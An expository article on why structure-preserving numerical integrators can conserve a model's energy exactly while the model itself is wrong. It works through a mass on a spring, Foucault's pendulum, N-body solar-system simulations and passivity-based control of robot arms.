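# Exact energy conservation in a wrong physical model

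## The model's energy function, the integrator and the real system

Computer simulations of mechanical systems, such as planetary orbits, molecules and robot arms, usually start from a formula for the system's energy. Because an isolated system neither gains nor loses energy, numerical analysts have designed time-stepping methods that keep the simulated energy constant, or within a narrow band, for millions of steps. These methods belong to the family of structure-preserving integrators, and the energy they conserve is the one in the formula. If the formula contains a wrong mass, or leaves out friction or a force between two parts, the simulation conserves the wrong energy as precisely as it would the right one. It can therefore pass every internal check of its energy and still predict the wrong motion.

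### Hamilton's equations for a mass on a spring

A block of mass m slides along a track, and a spring of stiffness k ties it to a wall. Let q be the block's displacement from its rest position and p its momentum, which is mass times velocity. The energy is

H(q, p) = p²/(2m) + kq²/2,

the energy of motion plus the energy stored in the spring. Physicists call such a function of positions and momenta a Hamiltonian. The whole motion follows from it through Hamilton's equations:

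dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

For the block, these equations become dq/dt = p/m, which restates the definition of momentum, and dp/dt = −kq, which is Newton's second law with the spring's restoring force. The block oscillates with angular frequency ω = √(k/m) and period 2π/ω. In phase space, the plane with coordinates q and p, its state moves around an ellipse on which H is constant.

By the chain rule, dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt). Substituting Hamilton's equations for the two time derivatives makes the two products cancel, so H stays constant. This works for any H, correct or not, so a constant energy is no evidence that the modeller chose the right one. *Geometric integrators and the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo method* (Bou-Rabee and Sanz-Serna, 2017) gives the same argument for any number of degrees of freedom, where the cancellation comes from the antisymmetry of a matrix.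 It adds that many systems that are not Hamiltonian also conserve some energy function.

When all the starting points in a small patch of the (q, p) plane follow Hamiltonian motion for the same length of time, the patch shifts and stretches, but its area does not change. With several positions and momenta, the motion preserves the sum of the oriented areas of a two-dimensional patch's projections onto the separate (q, p) planes. Mathematicians call a map with this property symplectic, and a system of equations is Hamiltonian exactly when its motion over any length of time is a symplectic map.

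### Two kinds of error

A real block on a track meets air drag, heats its spring a little with every swing, and has a mass that must be measured. The modeller includes some of this in an energy function and leaves out the rest. The simulator's energy function is called the model Hamiltonian, H_m, and the real system's Hamiltonian, if it has one, is called H_true. Hamilton's equations for H_m have an exact solution, but it can be written down only in simple cases such as the spring. A computer instead produces a list of points at times 0, h, 2h and so on, where h is the step size.

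Integration error is the difference between this computed path and the exact solution of the model's equations. Model error, or misspecification, is the difference between that exact solution and what the real system does. An engineer who compares a simulation with a measurement sees the sum of the two errors, which can partly cancel.

For a method of order ν, the integration error over a fixed stretch of time shrinks in proportion to h^ν, so halving the step h cuts a second-order method's error by a factor of about four. Model error does not depend on h. A faster computer or a better integrator brings the computed path closer to the exact solution for H_m, but that solution is still wrong if H_m is wrong.

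### Euler's rule and leapfrog on the oscillator

For a block of unit mass, H = (p² + ω²q²)/2. Euler's rule, the simplest integrator, holds the velocity and force at their current values for a time h, so the new q is q + hp and the new p is p − hω²q. Substituting these into H shows that each step multiplies the energy by 1 + h²ω². At hω = 0.1, which is about 63 steps per period, the energy grows by 1% per step and by 87% per period. A smaller step slows the growth but does not stop it. Sanz-Serna (2015), in the encyclopedia entry *Symplectic Methods*, describes the effect as negative dissipation, in which the computed points behave like those of an oscillator with friction of the wrong sign.

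Leapfrog costs hardly more. A step consists of half a kick, a drift and another half kick:

1. p_half = p − (h/2)ω²q
2. q_new = q + h·p_half
3. p_new = p_half − (h/2)ω²q_new

The method is also named after Verlet, who brought it to molecular dynamics in 1967, and Störmer, who used higher-order variants in 1907 to compute the paths of charged particles in the aurora. Hairer, Lubich and Wanner (2003), in *Geometric numerical integration illustrated by the Störmer–Verlet method*, trace it to Newton's *Principia* of 1687, which uses it to prove Kepler's second law. Each kick is the exact motion for the potential part of the energy, and each drift is the exact motion for the kinetic part, so both are symplectic. The method is therefore symplectic too, because a composition of symplectic maps is symplectic.

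Multiplying the three lines out gives

q_new = (1 − h²ω²/2)q + hp,
p_new = (1 − h²ω²/2)p − hω²(1 − h²ω²/4)q,

and if one substitutes these into the expression

p² + ω²q²(1 − h²ω²/4),

it comes back unchanged. Leapfrog conserves this quantity exactly, apart from rounding. It is not twice the energy, which would be p² + ω²q², but at hω = 0.1 the two differ only by a factor of 0.9975 on the second term. The computed points therefore lie on an ellipse of slightly the wrong shape, and the energy H moves up and down by 0.25%, twice per period, for as long as the run lasts.

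The computed solution also moves around the ellipse slightly too fast. Each step advances the oscillation by an angle θ with sin(θ/2) = hω/2, so the computed frequency is (2/h)·arcsin(hω/2), or approximately ω(1 + h²ω²/24). For hω = 0.1 it is 0.042% too high. Unlike the energy error, the phase error accumulates. For a run with 32 steps per period, Bou-Rabee and Sanz-Serna report a relative error in position and momentum of 1% after one period and 10% after ten. The frequency formula also gives 1% after one period.

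The conserved expression also shows where leapfrog breaks down. Once hω exceeds 2, the factor 1 − h²ω²/4 is negative, and the points lie on a hyperbola, which runs off to infinity. With hω = π, Bou-Rabee and Sanz-Serna report a relative error of about 46 after one period and about 5 × 10¹⁷ after ten, even though the method still conserves p² + ω²q²(1 − h²ω²/4) exactly. So even within pure numerics, a conserved quantity is weak evidence that a solution is accurate. At small h, the points stay near the right curve because the conserved quantity has closed level curves and is close to H.

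### The modified Hamiltonian

The spring is unusual because one can write down its conserved quantity in full. Other systems have an approximate counterpart. A symplectic integrator applied to H_m produces points extremely close to an exact solution for a slightly different energy function, the modified Hamiltonian, which depends on the step size. With a non-symplectic integrator such as Euler's rule, the modified system is no longer Hamiltonian, and the energy may drift steadily up or down.

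Sanz-Serna illustrates this on a pendulum that starts from rest at an angle of 2 radians, using a simpler relative of leapfrog and a coarse step of h = 0.5. The computed points visibly miss the true curve of constant energy but lie almost perfectly on the curve of constant modified energy. His modified energy includes only the first correction, which is h/2 times the product of the derivatives of the original energy's kinetic and potential parts. Further corrections in higher powers of h improve the match up to a point. The full series generally does not converge, so for most systems no modified Hamiltonian reproduces the integrator exactly. Neishtadt proved that stopping the series at a suitable place makes the remaining mismatch per step exponentially small in 1/h. The error in H_m itself therefore stays of the order of h^ν over times that grow exponentially as h shrinks.

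Moan and Niesen (2013), in *On an asymptotic method for computing the modified energy for symplectic methods*, measured that tiny mismatch. They ran leapfrog on a pendulum for 100 time units, using 120-digit arithmetic to keep rounding from hiding the effect. The drift in the modified energy fell off as exp(−c/h), as the theory predicts. It followed the same law for a planet on an elliptical orbit. The law held much better for nearly circular orbits than for elongated ones, and the computation became unstable beyond a critical elongation that depended on the step size.

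Their comparison of three integrators on the planet also shows that a method can conserve its modified energy less well than another and still be more accurate. Blanes and Moan's fourth-order method typically makes position errors a thousand times smaller than Yoshida's fourth-order method for the same amount of computation. Yet its modified energy drifted the most of the three, slightly more than Yoshida's, while that of second-order leapfrog drifted the least.

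The symplectic property still matters. Hairer and colleagues compare leapfrog with a non-symplectic method of the same order, due to Runge, on an orbit of eccentricity 0.6. The two methods take an identical first step and very similar early ones, but over a longer run Runge's method deteriorates badly while leapfrog preserves the character of the orbit. This advantage depends on a constant step size h. If a program changes h during the run, the modified Hamiltonian changes too, and Sanz-Serna warns that a naive variable-step implementation loses most of the benefit.

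### Methods that conserve the model's energy itself

The average vector field method keeps H_m exactly constant. It uses the average force and velocity along the straight line from the old state to the new one, rather than their values at one point. Because the new state appears on both sides of the formula, the computer has to solve an equation at every step.

Let g be the gradient of H_m averaged along the line. The change in H_m over the step is the dot product of g and the change in the state. The method makes the change in the state equal to h·Sg, where S is the antisymmetric matrix in Hamilton's equations. The dot product of g and Sg is zero for any antisymmetric S, so H_m does not change. *Preserving energy resp. dissipation in numerical PDEs using the "Average Vector Field" method* (Celledoni, Grimm and colleagues, 2012) states the result for an arbitrary energy function, with no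 condition linking that function to a physical system.

Celledoni and colleagues also compare exact energy conservation with the symplectic property and find neither better in every respect. Exact conservation can stabilise a computation with large steps, and it makes the step size easier to vary. The symplectic property imposes n(2n − 1) conditions for n positions and n momenta, whereas energy conservation imposes one, and it can be essential for getting long-run statistics right. Because a symplectic method does not force the energy error to zero, that error can also serve as a check on the run. But they caution that this check may give a false sense of security, because neither a conserved energy nor a small energy error ensures a reliable simulation.

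On the spring, the average vector field method coincides with a symplectic one, the implicit midpoint rule, which evaluates force and velocity halfway between the old and the new state. It therefore keeps both area and energy exactly constant. The computed points lie on the correct ellipse but at the wrong times, since each step advances the oscillation by an angle θ with tan(θ/2) = hω/2. At hω = 0.1, the frequency is 0.083% too low, which is twice leapfrog's frequency error.

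### The Ge–Marsden result

The midpoint rule's behaviour on the spring is an instance of a general theorem named after Zhong Ge and Jerrold Marsden, which goes back to their paper *Lie-Poisson Hamilton-Jacobi theory and Lie-Poisson integrators* (1988). As Tupper states it in *A Non-Existence Result for Hamiltonian Integrators*, if a Hamiltonian system conserves nothing besides its energy, then any integrator that is both symplectic and exactly energy-conserving computes exact trajectories of that system, up to a change in the timing.

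*Vakonomic Fluids* (2026) outlines why a symplectic integrator that conserves the energy H can follow the model's exact path. A symplectic integrator behaves locally as if some function K generated its motion. The Poisson bracket {A, B} = (∂A/∂q)(∂B/∂p) − (∂A/∂p)(∂B/∂q) gives the rate at which A changes when B generates the motion, so conserving H requires {H, K} = 0. If only functions of H satisfy this condition, K must be a function of H. Hamilton's equations for K are then those for H multiplied by a factor that is constant along each trajectory, which changes the speed but not the path. A planet in a central field also conserves angular momentum, so the argument applies to it only after one has used the rotational symmetry to eliminate variables.

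Exact trajectories cannot be computed for most systems of practical interest, so numerical analysts take the theorem to mean that a general-purpose method can be symplectic or conserve energy exactly, but not both. Tupper proved this for systems with one position and one momentum. His argument starts with a free particle. A practical integrator evaluates the energy function at only finitely many points, so he can add a low hill to the potential energy where the integrator takes no sample. Starting at the foot of the hill, the integrator takes the same step as on flat ground, although a real particle would slow down. Starting far away, it also takes the flat-ground step, which is correct there. An integrator that conserved both area and energy would need the same rescaling of time in both places, and no single rescaling fits both.

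Apparent exceptions to the theorem depend on what counts as one integrator. *On the Existence of Energy-Preserving Symplectic Integrators Based upon Gauss Collocation Formulae* (2010) describes a family of symplectic methods with a parameter that is reset at each step to conserve energy from the current point. With the parameter fixed, the map is symplectic but does not conserve energy from other starting points. Shibberu, in *Is Symplectic-Energy-Momentum Integration Well-Posed?*, argues that varying the step size does not avoid the theorem either, because a variable-step symplectic method becomes a constant-step method in an enlarged phase space, where the theorem applies.

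If timing counts, a symplectic method's energy error can be a poor proxy for its trajectory error. The midpoint rule on the spring has zero energy error, but its phase error grows with every period. A blog post on leapfrog, *Symplectic Integrators Bound Energy Error*, nevertheless credits Ge and Marsden with suggesting that energy error is a good proxy. The theorem's "exact" trajectories are those of H_m, and taking them for the real system's is a larger misreading. If the model oscillator has the wrong mass, an integrator that met both conditions would reproduce the motion of an oscillator with that wrong mass.

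### How large the two errors are

Suppose the real block has unit mass but the modeller enters 1.1. The stiffness is correct and there is no friction. The model's frequency is then ω/√1.1, which is 4.65% too low. The model's energy is constant, and an exact solution of its equations has no integration error. The following figures compare the error caused by the wrong mass with the integration errors at hω = 0.1, after the real block has completed 100 periods.

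| Source of error | Variation in the model's energy | Frequency | Phase after 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leapfrog, correct mass | 0.25%, bounded | 0.042% high | 0.042 of a cycle ahead (15°) |
| Midpoint rule, correct mass | none | 0.083% low | 0.083 of a cycle behind (30°) |
| Exact solution, mass 10% too large | none | 4.65% low | 4.65 cycles behind (1,675°) |

The error in the mass shifts the frequency about 110 times as much as leapfrog does. If the block started from rest at full stretch, it is back there after 100 periods. Leapfrog with the correct mass puts it at 97% of full stretch. The exact solution with the wrong mass is off by more than four periods and puts the block on the other side of the rest position, at 57% of full stretch. The energy varies only in the row with the smallest phase error.

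Reducing the step size does not correct the error caused by the wrong mass. Leapfrog raises the frequency slightly, which offsets a little of the model error. With mass 1.1 and the same step size, the computed frequency is 4.62% below the real one. As h goes to zero, the integration error vanishes and the discrepancy rises to 4.65%. In a convergence test, the results would therefore converge to the wrong value.

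The comparison also helps in deciding how small a step is worth using. Leapfrog at hω = 0.1 shifts the frequency as much as a 0.08% error in the mass would. If the mass is measured to only 1%, a smaller step makes the computed path follow H_m more closely but does not make the prediction more trustworthy. Sanz-Serna makes the more general point that when the coefficients of H come from measurement, the most one can hope for is an integrator that disturbs H by no more than the existing uncertainty. This is a sensible standard, but it requires a realistic estimate of the uncertainty in H, which the modeller cannot get from the integrator.

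A safety result obtained in simulation holds for the model, and it carries over to the real machine only as far as the model error allows. This applies both to a proof that a controller never drives a robot arm past a certain speed and to a million simulated test runs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that developers state the world model explicitly, alongside a safety specification and a verifier, so that others can at least inspect the assumptions behind a guarantee. Conserving integrators do prevent one class of failure. In a simulator that uses Euler's rule, a bouncing spring gains energy from numerical error, and an optimizer that scores plans by speed or height can find plans that exploit this. Leapfrog limits the numerical gain on the free oscillator to a quarter of a percent at hω = 0.1, however long the run, and the average vector field method removes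 it. Neither method stops an optimizer from exploiting a mass that the modeller entered wrongly.

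## Why a conserved energy does not show that the model is right

The oscillator with the wrong mass kept its energy constant because Hamiltonian models of every size do. A simulation can even conserve the real system's energy while moving through the wrong states. Evaluating the model's energy on measured data is a better test, but it misses some large errors, as a pendulum in Paris illustrates. The same algebra also guarantees that a robot arm under a simple controller stays within bounds even if every mass in the engineer's model is wrong.

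### Every energy function passes its own check

In matrix form, the cancellation that keeps the block's energy constant takes one line for a system of any size. Collect the n positions and n momenta in one vector x with 2n components, and write ∇H_m for the vector of the partial derivatives of H_m. Hamilton's equations then take the form

dx/dt = J∇H_m,

where J consists of four n × n blocks: zeros on the diagonal, the identity matrix at the top right and minus the identity at the bottom left. This matrix is antisymmetric, which means that exchanging its rows and columns reverses its sign. For any vector a, the number aᵀJa therefore equals its own negative, so it must be zero. Setting a = ∇H_m gives

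dH_m/dt = (∇H_m)ᵀJ∇H_m = 0.

A constant energy thus has probability 1 whether H_m is right or wrong, so observing it does not change the odds that H_m is right. The same is true of an energy function that a neural network has learned from data.

The check does test the program. Suppose a programmer enters a stiffness 10% too high in the routine that computes the force, but the correct value in the routine that reports the energy. For a block released at full stretch, the reported energy then rises by 10% and falls back twice per period, so the bug is easy to spot. If both routines read the same wrong stiffness from one file, the reported energy stays flat. Energy drift can also indicate an unsuitable integrator or a time step that is too large. The faults that the check detects are all in how the program solves the model's equations.

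In *On the accuracy of symplectic integrators for secularly evolving planetary systems*, Rein, Brown and Tamayo (2019) simulated the Sun and eight planets over 20 million years with several integrators. They treat their most accurate run as the true solution of their model but stress that it is not the true solution of the real Solar System. The model merges the Earth and the Moon into one body and omits tides, the Sun's loss of mass and the minor planets.

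Rein and colleagues compared their integrators using secular frequencies, the slow rates at which the planets' elongated orbits turn. With small enough time steps, the integrators agreed on these frequencies to 10⁻⁹ arcseconds per year. They gave 7.422 arcseconds per year for the frequency associated with Venus. Laskar and colleagues had earlier obtained 7.453, using different starting data and including several of the effects that Rein and colleagues omitted. The difference between the two models' results is about 30 million times the difference between the integrators' results. Better energy conservation could not have reduced the difference between the models, although it is harmless for most purposes because the inner planets' frequencies drift over time and have little physical meaning beyond a precision of one part in a hundred.

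### Conserving the true energy is one condition among 2n

Suppose that a simulation conserves H_true itself. At each point of phase space, the simulated motion has a velocity vector f with 2n components, one for each of the n positions and n momenta. Energy conservation requires the dot product of ∇H_true and f to be zero. This is a single linear equation, so it rules out one direction of motion and leaves 2n − 1 independent directions. For a six-joint robot arm, f has twelve components, and the energy check constrains one combination of them.

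If energy is conserved exactly in a system with one position and one momentum, only the timing can be wrong, as with the midpoint rule on the spring. With two or more positions, the states with a given energy form a surface of at least three dimensions, and a path can go anywhere on it. Checking other conserved quantities restricts the path only a little more. The Sun and eight planets have 54 position and momentum coordinates. Energy, total momentum, angular momentum and the uniform motion of the centre of mass fix ten numbers, which leaves 44 unchecked.

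Tupper (2006), in *Computing Statistics for Hamiltonian Systems*, tested how large the errors can be in the unconstrained directions. In his first test system, two soft discs of radius 0.1 move in a box of side 1. They travel at constant velocity until they overlap each other or a wall, and a stiff spring force then pushes them apart. Over very long runs, he recorded the horizontal momentum of the first disc divided by the length of the combined momentum vector, sampling only while nothing was touching. If the system is ergodic, meaning that a long path visits all states of the given energy in the same proportions wherever it starts, the momentum vector points equally often in every direction of a four-dimensional space. The exact distribution of the recorded ratio is then a semi-ellipse between −1 and 1.

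Tupper compared leapfrog with three step-and-project methods. These methods take an ordinary step, then shift the state along a chosen direction until the energy returns to its old value. The only unknown is the length of the shift, so there is only one equation to solve. All three used the correct energy function and conserved it exactly.

With projected forward Euler, one disc eventually stood still while the other bounced between two opposite walls. With projected backward Euler, a variant that uses the force at the end of the step, both discs ended up following a square path around the box without touching. In both cases the histogram collapsed into one or two spikes. This happened at every step size, and with forward Euler a smaller step only delayed it.

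Tupper traces this to the collisions with the walls. Forward Euler gives a disc some spurious energy each time it hits a wall. After every step, the projection restores the correct total by removing the surplus from both discs, so the disc that hit the wall keeps part of its gain and the other loses energy. The faster disc then hits the walls more often and keeps gaining until it has all the energy.

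A projected fourth-order Runge–Kutta method did better, but it still produced false peaks and troughs when it used the same number of force evaluations as leapfrog. With about four times as many, it came reasonably close to the right histogram. Leapfrog does not conserve the energy exactly, but it matched the exact distribution at all three step sizes Tupper tried.

The comparison favours leapfrog in some respects. Tupper had to restore leapfrog's energy every 1,000 steps because the abrupt contact forces made it drift, and he chose the systems and the statistic so that leapfrog's expected error was zero. In a second system, with three discs and no walls, all the projected methods approached the right histogram as the step shrank. He also suspects that the effect is weaker in systems with many particles. Even so, one clear case is enough to show that a simulation can have the right energy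 function, conserve it exactly and behave completely wrongly.

The projected methods do not preserve phase-space volume, the counterpart in 2n dimensions of the area that leapfrog preserves for the spring. According to Tupper, a method computes exact long-run statistics of an ergodic system if the method is also ergodic and preserves both energy and volume. Celledoni and colleagues observe that statistical mechanics needs only energy and volume preservation, so the full symplectic property may be irrelevant in fully chaotic systems.

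Energy is also a poor measure of accuracy when a method conserves it only approximately. *On the convergence of N-body simulations of the Solar System* (2025) reports 1,200 simulations of 5 billion years each, with time steps between 3 and 60 days. About 1% of the runs with steps below 6.5 days became unstable, as did about 2% of those with steps between 6.5 and 32 days. With longer steps, instabilities occurred much earlier and far more often. The energy error grew with step size as expected for a second-order method and did not reveal the changes at 6.5 and 32 days. The paper concludes that this error can only indicate whether something has gone catastrophically wrong. It recommends repeating a run with a different step and comparing the physical results that matter.

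For some questions, a crude energy criterion is good enough. *Are long-term N-body simulations reliable?* (2019) cites work by Portegies Zwart and Boekholt on groups of three mutually attracting bodies. They compared simulations with solutions of arbitrary precision and found that the statistics, such as the time until a group breaks up, were correct if the simulation conserved energy to one part in ten. Those solutions obeyed the same equations as the simulations, so the comparison could not reveal errors in the equations themselves.

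### The model's energy on a measured path

An engineer can also evaluate H_m on the recorded motion of the real system. If that system has no dissipation, H_true generates its motion, and along the real path

dH_m/dt = {H_m, H_true}.

Unlike {H_m, H_m}, this bracket need not be zero. Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Control-Oriented System Identification* that friction or resistance usually violates the condition about dissipation in practice. An engineer who applies the check to real recordings therefore has to allow for energy losses as well as noise.

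The check detects the error for the block with unit mass and a modelled mass of 1.1. When the model's energy, 1.1v²/2 + kq²/2, is computed from recordings of the block's actual position q and velocity v, it is 10% higher as the block passes its rest position than at full stretch. The error can't be detected from the simulator's own output, where this energy is constant.

Let D = H_m − H_true be the error in the energy function. Since {H_true, H_true} = 0, the rate of change above equals {D, H_true}. The model's energy is therefore constant along the real path whenever the real motion conserves D, and the check cannot detect such an error. This includes any D that is a function of H_true. For example, if H_m is 1.1 times H_true, the model follows the right path 10% too fast, but H_m is still constant on the real path.

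A system with rotational symmetry about a vertical axis also conserves its angular momentum L about that axis. Adding a multiple of L to the energy function makes the whole motion rotate steadily about the axis, and an energy check cannot detect the addition.

### Foucault's pendulum

In 1851 Léon Foucault hung a 28-kilogram bob on a 67-metre wire from the dome of the Panthéon in Paris. The plane of its swing slowly turned clockwise relative to the floor, because the floor was turning with the Earth. Suppose a modeller ignores the Earth's rotation. For small swings and unit mass, the energy function is

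H_m = (v_x² + v_y²)/2 + ω²(x² + y²)/2,

where x and y are horizontal displacements measured on the floor, v_x and v_y are the velocities, and ω² is the acceleration of gravity divided by the length of the wire. The real bob also feels the Coriolis force, which appears in any rotating frame of reference:

dv_x/dt = −ω²x + 2Ω_z v_y,
dv_y/dt = −ω²y − 2Ω_z v_x.

Here Ω_z is the vertical part of the Earth's rotation rate, equal to the full rate times the sine of the latitude. These equations neglect the much smaller centrifugal effect, which is proportional to Ω_z². If we differentiate H_m along the real motion, the terms with ω² cancel, leaving 2Ω_z v_x v_y − 2Ω_z v_y v_x, which is zero. The Coriolis force always acts at right angles to the velocity, so it does no work. Apart from the slow loss to air drag, the energy of the non-rotating model is therefore constant along the path of the real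 bob.

To use the bracket, we replace the velocities with the momenta p_x = v_x − Ω_z y and p_y = v_y + Ω_z x. The real pendulum's energy function is then that of the non-rotating pendulum minus Ω_z L, where L = xp_y − yp_x is the angular momentum. The error D is therefore a multiple of L. Because the non-rotating pendulum has no preferred direction, {H_m, L} = 0.

The Earth turns by 15.04° an hour, and the sine of the latitude of Paris is 0.753, so the pendulum's plane of swing turns by 11.3° an hour. After about eight hours, or some 1,740 swings, it is at right angles to the plane the model predicts. If the bob swings 3 metres to either side, the real bob and the modelled one are by then up to 4.2 metres apart, even though their energies are equal. Leapfrog preserves the model's symmetry about the vertical, so it keeps the simulated plane fixed at any step size.

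The non-rotating model also conserves the angular momentum relative to the floor, xv_y − yv_x, so checking this quantity would reveal the error, but the effect is small. If the real bob starts from rest at a distance a from the centre, the quantity rises to Ω_z a² each time the bob passes the middle and then returns to zero. This peak is only 0.014% of ωa², the value for a bob circling at distance a. The change in the direction of the swing is much easier to measure, because it is about 0.05° per swing and adds up over time.

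An integrator can introduce the same kind of error by itself. The Wisdom–Holman integrator, a standard tool for planetary systems, alternates between moving each planet along its exact orbit around the Sun and applying the much weaker pulls between planets. Symplectic correctors, which transform the variables at the start and at each output, add little computation and cut the integrator's energy error by a factor of about 1,000. Yet Rein and colleagues found that the correctors did not make the secular frequencies more accurate. The cause is a term in the modified Hamiltonian that hardly affects the energy but slowly turns the orbits' long axes, much as the Earth's rotation turns the plane of the pendulum.

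The total energy also depends little on light bodies. Jupiter has more than 5,000 times the mass of Mercury, so errors in Mercury's path have little effect on the total, as Rein and colleagues point out. But Mercury's orbit is the one most likely to become unstable over billions of years.

### A guarantee that holds for wrong masses

Energy arguments can still support a claim about a real machine if the claim holds for every model in a class that includes the machine, whatever its exact parameters. The standard example is passivity. Control engineers call a system passive if its stored energy never rises by more than the energy that enters through its inputs. Sivaranjani and colleagues define passivity using a nonnegative storage function V whose increase over any period is at most the integral of uᵀy, where u is the input and y the output. For a robot joint, u can be a torque and y the joint's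 velocity, so their product is power.

Consider an arm with n joints at angles q, turning with velocities v = dq/dt. Leaving gravity aside for the moment, its equation of motion is

M(q)dv/dt + C(q, v)v + f = u + τ.

The mass matrix M depends on the arm's posture, and C collects the centrifugal and Coriolis terms that arise as the posture changes. The vector f is the friction torque, u comes from the motors and τ from contact with the surroundings. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller sets

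u = K_P(q_d − q) − K_D v,

where q_d is the target posture and K_P and K_D are constant positive definite matrices. The motors then behave like a set of springs that pull the arm towards the target, together with dampers. *Global Stabilisation of Underactuated Mechanical Systems via PID Passivity-Based Control* (2016) credits Takegaki and Arimoto with the proof that this simple law brings an arm to its target despite its complicated dynamics.

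As storage function, take the arm's kinetic energy plus the energy in the controller's springs:

V = vᵀMv/2 + (q_d − q)ᵀK_P(q_d − q)/2.

The proof that V cannot rise by itself has three steps.

1. Differentiating V gives dV/dt = vᵀM(dv/dt) + vᵀ(dM/dt)v/2 − vᵀK_P(q_d − q).
2. Substituting the equation of motion and the control law makes the spring terms cancel. What remains is dV/dt = vᵀ(dM/dt − 2C)v/2 − vᵀK_D v − vᵀf + vᵀτ.
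3. With the usual choice of C, the matrix dM/dt − 2C is antisymmetric for every mechanical system of this type, so the first term is zero.

The damping term −vᵀK_D v cannot be positive, and neither can −vᵀf, because friction opposes the motion. Therefore

dV/dt ≤ vᵀτ.

*ME 599/699 Robot Modeling & Control Fall 2021* (2021), university course notes, works through the same cancellation for an arm without friction or contact. The last step again uses the antisymmetry identity, which holds for any masses in M, so the inequality is true of the real arm even if the engineer has every mass wrong.

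Suppose a single joint has a controller stiffness of 100 N·m/rad and starts from rest 1 radian from its target. Then V starts at 50 joules. Without contact, neither V nor the spring energy alone can exceed that, so the joint never moves more than 1 radian from the target, whether the arm is light or heavy. With damping and no gravity, the joint eventually comes to rest at the target. *Regulation*, a set of lecture slides on robotics, states this for any number of joints and any starting state.

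A speed limit requires information about the joint's moment of inertia. The kinetic energy is also at most 50 joules, which allows 10 radians per second if the moment of inertia is 1 kg·m² and 20 if it is 0.25. An engineer whose model has four times the real inertia would therefore calculate half the correct speed limit. A reliable lower bound on the inertia would be enough to set a valid limit. The inequality also doesn't determine the time of arrival, which depends on the inertia, damping and friction.

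The energy bound also does not guarantee accuracy once gravity acts. Engineers usually cancel gravity with a torque computed from a model. If the arm carries 1 kg more than the model assumes, half a metre from the joint, the uncancelled torque in the horizontal position is 4.9 N·m. The controller's spring deflects by about 0.05 radians, and the load hangs about 2.5 cm too low. The motion remains bounded, because the proof still holds when the uncancelled gravitational energy is added to V. That energy varies by at most 9.8 joules over a full turn, so the bound on the kinetic and spring energy rises from 50 to just under 60 joules.

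Passivity matters most in contact, since the engineer rarely has a model of everything the arm might touch. Two passive systems joined together form another passive system, so a passive arm and a passive object cannot generate energy between them. *Control Barrier Functions for Singularity Avoidance in Passivity-Based Manipulator Control* (2021) cites a theorem that any non-passive system will move without bound when joined to some particular passive system. Many engineers therefore regard passivity as necessary for safety, but it is not sufficient, because a person who pushes the arm supplies energy through τ, and V may then rise.

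The guarantee depends on assumptions about motors and sensors that no mass matrix contains. Every joint needs its own motor because, as *Global Stabilisation of Underactuated Mechanical Systems* explains, feedback cannot in general place the energy minimum at an arbitrary posture if there are fewer motors than joints. Each motor must also act where the sensor measures velocity, because otherwise torque times measured velocity is not the power that the motor delivers. A flexible gearbox between the two breaks this condition. *Force and state-feedback control for robots with non-collocated environmental and actuator forces* (2020) addresses robots on which the motors and the surroundings act at different points, and its controller uses measurements of external forces as well as joint motion. A velocity sensor that reads 10% too high only strengthens the damping, but one with a reversed sign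 makes the damping term add energy.

The controller must also respond without much delay. If its measurements are δ seconds old, the spring torque lags behind the motion and feeds energy into it. For a joint that oscillates at angular frequency ω, the average power that the controller removes is proportional to

K_D cos(ωδ) − (K_P/ω) sin(ωδ),

or approximately K_D − K_P δ for short delays. With a stiffness of 100 N·m/rad, a damping of 2 N·m·s/rad and an inertia of 1 kg·m², a frictionless joint starts to gain energy at a delay of about 20 milliseconds. Friction in the joint adds to K_D and so permits a longer delay. In *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023), the energy lost to friction serves as a passivity margin in this sense.

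A limit on motor torque is less of a problem. For a single joint, the limited controller acts like a weaker spring with damping, and the same kind of proof works.

Finally, the stiffness and the target must stay fixed during the motion. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026) considers an arm held by springs whose stiffness changes as it moves. Stiffening a stretched spring adds energy. In the one-joint example, raising the stiffness from 100 to 400 N·m/rad while the joint is 1 radian from its target adds 150 joules to V. The paper limits either the rate of stiffening or the stretch to address this. A planner can also add energy by shifting the target q_d back and forth in time with the arm's swing, even though the arm would be passive with any one of those targets held fixed.

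## Wrong masses and other wrong constants

A wrong constant does not change the form of the model's equations, so the modelled system still conserves energy and, where no outside force acts, momentum. But it may move at the wrong speed, need the wrong force for a given movement, or divide its momentum wrongly among its parts. Some of these errors are obvious from a recording of the free motion, while others have no effect until a motor acts.

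Consider an arm that swings without friction under gravity. It is a light rod of length l with a weight of mass m at its end, θ is its angle from hanging straight down, and a motor at the pivot can apply a torque τ. Its equation of motion is

ml² d²θ/dt² = −mgl sin θ + τ.

When the motor is off, the mass cancels from the equation of motion, d²θ/dt² = −(g/l) sin θ, so a wrong mass has no effect on the swings. But if the modeller enters a length of 1.01 m for a 1 m arm, the modelled swings take 0.5% too long, and after 100 swings the model is half a swing behind.

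### Why free motion does not fix the mass scale

The mass cancels because of a general property of mechanical systems. The Lagrangian L is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, written as a function of positions q and velocities v. The equations of motion follow from it:

d/dt(∂L/∂v) − ∂L/∂q = τ,

where τ stands for motor torques and other forces that the potential energy does not include. If we replace L with cL, for any positive constant c, the left side becomes c times as large. With τ = 0, we can divide by c and recover the original equations, so the free motion is the same. With τ present, the scaled system responds as the original one would to a torque of τ/c.

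For the arm, L = m(l²v²/2 + gl cos θ), where v = dθ/dt. The mass multiplies the whole expression, so halving it halves the Lagrangian. The energy check on recorded motion fails to detect this error too, because the model's energy is always half the real energy.

Multiplying the Hamiltonian by a constant changes the speed of the motion. Multiplying the Lagrangian by a constant c leaves the timing unchanged, because the momenta ∂L/∂v are also multiplied by c and the Hamiltonian H(q, p) becomes cH(q, p/c).

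For the block on a spring, the Lagrangian scales by a constant factor only if the mass and the stiffness both change by that factor. If both are 10% too large, the frequency is still right, so recordings of the free oscillation determine only the ratio k/m. Friction does not make it possible to determine the mass and the stiffness separately unless its strength is known independently, because the decay of the swings determines only the ratio of the friction coefficient to the mass.

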